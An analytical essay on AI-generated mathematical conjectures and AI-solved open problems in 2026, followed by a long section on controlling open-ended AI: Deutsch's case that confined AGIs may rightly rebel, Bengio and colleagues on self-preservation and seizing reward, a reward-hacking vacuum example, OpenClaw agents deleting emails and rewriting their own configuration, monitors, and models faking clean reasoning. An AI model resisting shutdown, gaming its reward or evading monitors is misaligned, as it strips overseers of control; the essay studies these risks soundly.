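A new theorem often extends an old one by dropping an assumption, strengthening the conclusion or moving to a new setting. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) use this pattern to generate conjectures with an AI agent. The agent starts from one seed paper and follows citations to earlier and later work, recording the theorems it finds in a Theorem Evolution Graph. Each node holds a theorem's setting, assumptions, conclusion and source. An arrow from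 one theorem to another records what changed and what new idea the change required. When the agent finds a possible next step from the arrows, it drafts a conjecture, checks whether anyone has already proved or posed it, and keeps searching. It submits one conjecture at the end.

The researchers chose 30 seed papers. For each paper, one agent built a graph and another chose its own method. Both used Claude Opus 5.5, with the same tools, a budget of $7 and up to an hour. Three other language models then compared the two conjectures from each paper in both orders, and an overall preference counted only if it was the same in both. The judgements of separate qualities in the table count both orders, and the percentages leave out ties.

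| Quality | Preferred the graph agent | Preferred the other agent | Share for the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50 | 29 | 63% |
| Significance | 103 | 54 | 66% |
| Ambition | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Insight | 96 | 57 | 63% |
| Novelty | 59 | 43 | 58% |
| Clarity | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| Plausibility | 39 | 84 | 32% |

There were also 11 overall ties. The judges found the graph agents' conjectures more significant but less likely to be true, as one would expect of bolder guesses.

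A mathematician who had written 12 of the seed papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which agent had produced them. The mathematician preferred the graph agent's conjecture for 8 of the 12 papers and agreed with the majority of the models on 9. This comparison is a useful check on the models but weak evidence by itself, since 12 coin flips would split 8 to 4 or more unevenly about 39% of the time.

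The overall result is also weaker evidence than 79 independent judgements would be, because three models that judge the same pair will tend to agree. If the untied judgements were independent, a split at least this uneven would come up by chance only 2% of the time ($p=0.02$). When the researchers counted each seed paper once, the graph's share was still 63%, but $p$ rose to 0.13. The advantage may be real, but 30 papers are too few to establish it.

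Further tests suggest that any benefit comes from comparing theorems rather than from finding better papers. When both agents built graphs, it made almost no difference whether they used the papers the original graph agent had opened or those its rival had opened. When both agents had the graph agent's papers but only one built a graph, the judges preferred that one by 25 to 18, with 13 ties, though this could be chance too.

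The best example comes from Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take tokens from two piles and whoever takes the last token wins. The seed paper proves that if someone changes whether finitely many positions count as won or lost, the losing positions eventually return to their old pattern, shifted by whole numbers. Both agents conjectured that this also holds for a related family of games, and both found by computation that it fails. The agent without a graph went back to the original game and proposed a narrower refinement. The agent with a graph recorded the failure, kept reading, and found a 2009 theorem in which the shift is a fraction. It then conjectured a formula that covers both theorems.

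This is conjecture in the full sense, because the failed guess pointed towards a better one. But people chose the seed papers, and the instructions set the criteria for which conjectures were worth working on. None of the conjectures has a proof yet.

### The problems AI solved in 2026

Progress in settling conjectures was much faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any year was four. In mid-August, *Q* (2026), an assessment of how much AI has sped up discovery, had counted only three problems from five well-known lists that were solved with AI that year.

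On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of these and settled special cases of another 27%. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them, typically with about three hours of computing each.

One of the papers concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that they lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge that narrows with height. The model's 199-page proof, which Lean has checked, rules them out in an eighth of the width on each side. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, and describes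 its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Six weeks later, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with Claude, superseding this result.

Another paper settles whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients have solutions in fractions. The question had stayed open because nobody could find the right kind of formula to define the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof doesn't use such a definition.

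In August, Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described AI's results as either counterexamples or known techniques applied to existing problems. Counterexamples are no longer a large part of AI's results. They make up 21% of OpenAI's release, and djbinder found that among the top 300 problems they account for a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade. They are more common for less famous conjectures. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), models attempted 200 conjectures sampled from recent papers and offered 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, 84% of which held up when language models reviewed them. Recent conjectures have probably survived fewer attempts to refute them.

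Schneier's other category describes many of the proofs fairly well, but it isn't much of a criticism. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recalls the saying that mathematicians apply the same few tricks again and again. One of his own is to replace a geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he says could hardly be further apart, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the papers with "clever new ideas". A plan for a proof is a guess that can fail, and these systems evidently make good guesses even with a fixed goal, as AlphaGo did.

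### Who chose the problems

The solved problems came from people. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and many of AI's earlier successes in 2026 were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). djbinder's count could not have shown an AI choosing a problem, because a problem ranks highly in it only after people have written about the problem many times. *What makes a theorem interesting?* says more broadly that AI's contributions pursued fixed objectives within concepts that mathematicians already had.

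When proving a theorem, a model chooses which intermediate statements to aim for, and some of these may be new and interesting. But it can judge them by whether they help prove the theorem. A mathematician who proposes a new subject has no such theorem to judge it by, so these results don't answer Deutsch, whose argument is about choosing what to pursue.

Models can also choose among existing problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs. Leech and colleagues report that 90 of the 500 are also in OpenAI's release. The ranking depends on fame as well as mathematical significance, so it partly repeats earlier human judgements.

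Choosing new problems may soon matter more than solving old ones. Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao's warning that people are using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Tao also fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas if AI users rush to solve them first.

Machines can supply more questions. An agent described in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) produced 665 problems in differential geometry. Many were new to experts, who considered them worth researching, but the paper calls the problems "not so exciting" and says none compares with the Poincaré conjecture. That is a harsh standard, since hardly any problems posed by people would meet it either, and the importance of the Poincaré conjecture took decades to become clear.

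Graffiti's inequalities are still a clear case of mathematicians taking up questions that a program posed. The new sieve in OpenAI's paper on the zeta function may become a case of mathematicians taking up a concept that a model developed. Four other papers in the same release cite that paper, and Leech and colleagues point to follow-up work outside the release. However, the model developed the sieve for a problem that people had set.

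A good test would be to publish human and machine conjectures together, without saying which are which, and after some years count how many papers build on each. Counting how many have been proved would be a poor measure, because a model can now settle a hard problem in an afternoon.

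## Keeping control of a system that can change its goals

The systems that settled many conjectures in 2026 worked on problems that people gave them. An equally capable system that could choose its own goals might choose harmful ones. Deutsch believes restricting what a thinking system can consider would be wrong and would eventually provoke a revolt. Many AI safety researchers believe leaving such a system free would be far more dangerous. The disagreement is partly moral, but much of it is about how capable minds behave, and there is already some evidence about that.

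### Rights or restraint

Deutsch counts any program that can create explanations as a person, because he takes Popper's account of knowledge to imply that all thinkers work in fundamentally the same way. He therefore considers building an AGI that couldn't help playing chess as immoral as raising a child without the capacity to choose a path in life. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. Deutsch argues that a mind in that position would be entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some would.

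He accepts that AGIs could be very dangerous, exactly as people are, and that some will be criminals. His remedy is to give them full human rights and make them members of an open society, where people mostly obey the law for reasons other than fear of punishment. None of this applies to existing AI. In his view, a voice assistant is not a disabled AGI, so restricting what it can do doesn't harm it.

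Two of his premises are philosophical: that whatever creates explanations is a person, and that persons have a right to think freely. No experiment could settle them. His claims about safety also depend on empirical premises: that confined minds tend to rebel, that AGIs will absorb the values of the society that raises them, that people can keep up with AGIs, and that a mind with a single imposed goal is bad at solving unforeseen problems.

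The opposing case starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind's capability and its goals are independent, so a highly intelligent mind could care only about making paper clips. This is a claim about which minds are possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds three largely empirical claims. It argues that current training can't reliably give a system the goals its developers intend, that a capable agent with almost any goal will have a reason to keep itself running, and that agreements between two powers tend to last only while neither can be sure of winning a fight.

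Both sides therefore expect trouble from a capable agent with one imposed goal. Deutsch expects the agent to reject the goal, while Bengio and colleagues worry that it will pursue the goal so effectively that it causes harm.

The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin it was trained to reach, supports the claim about training. The claim about self-preservation follows from simple planning, since a system can't achieve anything while it is off, but only experiments can show how strongly real systems act to preserve themselves. The evidence that confined minds rebel comes from human slaves, who had wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them. A system that has only ever had its assigned goal might have no reason to rebel, though Deutsch would deny that such a system thinks.

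His comparison with raising children is weakest on shared values. Children share their parents' biology as well as their culture, and an AGI would have only the culture. Language models get much of human culture from their training text, but that text includes humanity's long record of deceit. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) leaves open whether a search modelled on evolution would produce agents with values like ours. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that selection can make evolved creatures friendly. But an attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees, and the cane toads released to solve a problem in Australia caused havoc and didn't solve it. Capable reasoners might converge on moral truths anyway if those truths are objective, but philosophers dispute whether they are.

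Deutsch argues that people could keep up with an AGI because any general-purpose computer can emulate any other, so a human brain can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory. He says technology can supply both, since whatever speeds up AGIs will speed up people too. This may eventually be true, but people might not keep up in the years before then. If an AGI thought a thousand times faster than a person, a plan that took it one day would take the person almost three years.

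The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that nobody can credibly punish a mind that can restore itself from a backup. Deutsch replies that the original would have to share its hardware with any running copy, and that courts could fine an AGI by taking some of its resources. A fine works only if the courts are stronger than the AGI, which brings back the problem of the balance of power. Bengio and colleagues compare highly capable AI agents to an invasive species, because developers design them to do what people now do, and native species often decline when they face a much stronger competitor. Equal rights might add to the imbalance, because they would presumably include a vote, and an AGI that could afford a million computers could run a million copies of itself, each with a vote.

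In his answer to the paper-clip story, Deutsch's remaining premise, he expects a mind with a single imposed goal to fail when it meets difficulties nobody foresaw, as he thinks static societies did for hundreds of thousands of years. AlphaGo and the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against this, because they were inventive in pursuing goals they couldn't revise. But Go and mathematics have exact rules, and a system that tried to take over the world would meet many more kinds of surprise. The evidence therefore weakens his premise without refuting it, and I would not want to rely on that premise for safety.

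### Why open-ended search is hard to make safe

The designer of an ordinary program usually turns what they want directly into a score. In an open-ended search, the score is often only a guess about what will lead to the result they want. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants, what the search selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, they suppose that somebody had set up biological evolution to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people pursue food and sex, which used to serve reproduction, and can set those desires aside for justice or art.

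According to Ecoffet and colleagues, nearly everything of moral worth came from people's ability to break away from what evolution selected for. Safety researchers usually try to prevent this kind of departure, so the aims of open-endedness and safety conflict. However, people are judging the departure by values that it gave them. A designer who wanted people to have as many descendants as possible would regard birth control as a disaster. A machine that broke away from its designers' goals might approve of the result just as much as people approve of theirs.

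*Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their 2025 paper, begins with the problem that an open-ended system is supposed to surprise people. If the system makes scientific discoveries, one of them could help somebody make a biological weapon. But an unpredictable system isn't necessarily harmful, and its methods can be surprising even when its aims are not. AlphaGo's opponents couldn't predict its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win. The danger is greatest when both the methods and the aims can change.

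Sheth and colleagues also warn that safety tests go out of date. Let $h(A)$ be the harm that product $A$ does, and let $M_t$ be what the observer has learned from the first $t$ products. The estimated risk is

$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t],$$

and a product passes if this is at most some limit $\epsilon$. They say that certification fails when one product passes and a later one, $A_{t^*}$, does not:

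$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon,\qquad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon,\qquad t<t'<t^*.$$

As written, this describes the easier case. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$, so the observer can already tell that the later product is too risky. A worse failure would be

$$R_t(A_{t^*})\le\epsilon<R_{t^*}(A_{t^*}),$$

where the later product looks safe in advance and the observer discovers the risk only once it exists.

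Two examples involve OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on its user's accounts. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when it compressed its record of the session, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The deleted emails are weak evidence about open-ended systems, because an agent with an ordinary, fixed task can also lose an instruction. The second case is better evidence, because its owner would have learned little from a safety test on the first day about the agent running two weeks later.

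Parts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent with one tool for reading private messages and another for posting on a public website can publish the messages, even though a tester might reasonably approve each tool. The public collection of add-on skills for OpenClaw grew to more than 5,400 within about two months, which makes over 14 million possible pairs, too many to test. An audit found 512 security vulnerabilities in the collection. Agents that each behave well alone can likewise settle into a harmful pattern when they interact.

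### What researchers propose

Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, but they suggest some useful experiments. In one, researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random numbers. If the copies produced similar things, designers could partly predict what such a search does. If the results differed widely, one safe run would be only weak evidence that the next would be safe.

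Another experiment would use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind in a grid. The researchers would list some cells to fill and others to avoid, and the program would have to fill the first group with excellent candidates without ever finding one for the second. This would measure how much harder it is to fill some cells when the search must avoid others. On Picbreeder, an image of a car descended from an image of a frog, so a search that had to avoid frogs might never have reached the car.

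Sheth and colleagues propose continuous oversight. Monitors that need little compute would screen everything a system produces and pass suspicious cases to monitors that need more, or to people. Designers could also keep the search close to behaviour known to be safe and limit how much each product may differ from the last. Such a limit gives people time to inspect the products, but it doesn't prevent drift. A system that may change 1% of its code in each version could replace all of it in 100 versions. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary of their paper, adds that very tight constraints could remove the creativity that makes these systems valuable.

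They also suggest overseers that evolve along with the system. This would help with tests that go out of date, but something stable has to determine whether a new overseer is better than the old one. Otherwise the system may simply learn to satisfy its overseer, much as the evolving writers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine gained their own reviewer's approval.

Sheth and colleagues describe speed, novelty and safety as a trilemma in which improving any two must worsen the third. They don't prove this, and it seems too strong. For example, a faster proof checker lets a system test more new proofs per hour without accepting more bad ones. The trade-off is real for a given set of tools, so it is worth developing better ones.

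### When the fixed goal is the mistake

Keeping the goal fixed doesn't remove the danger, because the goal may be wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for the dirt it collects. It might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

Suppose the room contains 100 grams of dirt, the vacuum collects 10 grams a minute, and each gram earns a point. An honest vacuum finishes in ten minutes with 100 points. One that spends its first five minutes puncturing the bag earns

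$$10(T-5)$$

points in a run of $T$ minutes, which is more than 100 whenever the run lasts longer than 15 minutes. In a ten-minute test the honest vacuum wins by 100 to 50. In an hour the punctured one wins by 550 to 100, and the floor is still dirty. A better motor makes things worse. If both vacuums collect 20 grams a minute, the honest one still earns 100 points but the punctured one earns 1,100.

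The owner will want to switch the vacuum off, but each extra hour it stays on earns another 600 points at the original speed. A household robot is unlikely to do much to stop the owner. Bengio and colleagues are concerned about a much more capable system with an equally mistaken score, which would also gain by staying on and would be better able to do so. They add that the best way for an agent to maximise reward, if it can, is to take control of the reward itself and then protect it.

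A system that could revise its goal might detect that the floor is dirty and stop pursuing the points. It might also adopt a goal that the owner likes even less, since being able to revise a goal doesn't determine what the new one will be. People can still correct a fixed objective if the system lets them. A mistake by a developer or the system is therefore most dangerous when people can no longer correct it.

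### What each design leaves open

One way to keep a system correctable is to let it think more freely than it can act. The table compares five designs by how much each lets a system conjecture, play (do something because it is interesting) and invent goals.

| Design | Conjecture | Play | Inventing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free proposals with human selection | Yes | Mostly by people | By people |
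| Open search inside a simulation | Yes, if the generator is good | Possible inside | Possible inside |
| Scientist AI | Yes, by a fixed standard | No | No |
| Revisable goals under fixed limits | Yes | Within the limits | Within the limits |
| Microsoft's draft code of conduct | Yes | Within a task | Little |

**Human selection.** The system proposes whatever it likes and people decide what happens next, as they did on Picbreeder. This keeps judgement with people but doesn't scale. Each failed attempt to breed the skull again went through 4.5 million pictures, and one person looking at each for five seconds would need about three years of full-time work. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of people's preferences to do most of the choosing, but the system could learn to exploit that model. The system could also learn to write convincing but wrong proposals, and so act through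 the people who are supposed to stop it. This risk is small with pictures and much greater with computer programs, which people may run without understanding them.

**Simulation.** Agents in a simulated world could pursue any goal and damage each other without affecting the real world. Problems begin when something leaves the simulation. An agent that is careful in a simulation without vases may still break one in a real house. Ecoffet and colleagues propose an easy way to rehearse this move, which is to train POET's walkers in one simulator and test them in another with different physical constants. This can reveal brittle skills, though both simulators may omit the same feature of the real world.

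Information can also leave a simulation. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a system confined to a closed computer can influence its operators, and a recipe for a poison is just as dangerous if it was discovered in a simulation. If the agents became able to think, Deutsch would also object that the simulation was a prison.

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that forms hypotheses and pursues no goals in the world. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Its training objective stays fixed and doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. They argue that the objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing should bring the system closer to it and make it safer. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and any real system would be an approximation.

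Even a system that only predicts can affect events. Suppose a bank will fail if its customers expect it to, and survive otherwise. Either forecast would come true if published, so the system can't choose between them by accuracy, and its choice decides whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the system for the probability of failure in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence. That question has one answer, and the system can't make its answer more accurate by influencing events.

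They also want it to estimate the chance that another AI agent's proposed action will do harm, and to block the action if that chance is too high. The limit has to account for how many actions the agent takes. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 10% a day.

Scientist AI could keep producing new conjectures if its generator is good, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to help design experiments. Play has no role in it, and people choose the questions. It also can't conclude that something other than probability should decide between theories, which was Deutsch's complaint about Bayesian reasoning. But the system is awkward for Deutsch's own view. If it creates explanations, he would have to call it a person, although it has no goals for anyone to suppress. If it doesn't, a system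 can be very useful to science without thinking in his sense.

The separation between thought and action is easy to undo. Someone can ask the system what to do next to reach a goal, follow the answer, report the result, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this loop turns the system into an agent, and they rely on security, law and further guardrails to prevent this use. A short program could run the loop, so safety would depend heavily on who has access.

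**Fixed limits.** A system could choose and revise its goals as long as it never breaks certain rules. Sheth and colleagues recommend such rules for open-ended systems, while accepting that the rules can't cover every danger. GenericAgent already works somewhat like this, with preset bans. This design leaves the most room for all three abilities, provided the rules restrict the system's actions rather than its ideas. A rule that deletes certain ideas before the system can consider them would also remove whatever those ideas might have led to.

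The OpenClaw cases show how the limits can fail. A system can lose a rule that is only an instruction in its memory, and it can change a rule kept in a file it can edit. A separate program that blocks forbidden actions is safer, but a clever system may still reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps.

Deutsch's objection to confinement is weaker here. He accepts that courts may punish AGIs, so he accepts limits on what they do. But citizens of an open society can criticise the law and try to change it. Designers could similarly let the system argue against a rule while people decide whether to change it. This would satisfy only part of his demand, because the system still wouldn't have equal rights.

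On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models. The code is meant to guide the models from 2027 and to keep the development of superintelligence under meaningful human control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

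Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls Microsoft's draft code of conduct a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* recounts an earlier interview in which he went further, saying that superintelligence must not have total autonomy or be able to improve itself or set its own goals. A model under such rules could still guess freely about how to do its work and explore whatever its task allowed, but people would supply the goals.

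Microsoft still has to train models to follow the code. A model might learn behaviour that resembles obedience only in the situations it trained on, just as the CoinRun agent's behaviour resembled seeking the coin only in training. The rule about reasoning has a further difficulty, because if training penalises reasoning that looks bad, a model could learn to write notes that merely look good. The rule about shutdown is more robust because it limits the damage even when developers have misjudged a model's goals. But shutting down an agent can't undo what it has already done, and a program it started on another computer may keep running.

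Deutsch has no reason to object to the code for models that don't think. He would object to it for an AGI, but his only guidance on telling the two apart is that people will know an AGI when they see one. Microsoft AI has opened the draft code to public consultation, so people can criticise its rules before any model has to follow them. On Deutsch's view, an AGI that had to follow the rules would also be entitled to criticise them.
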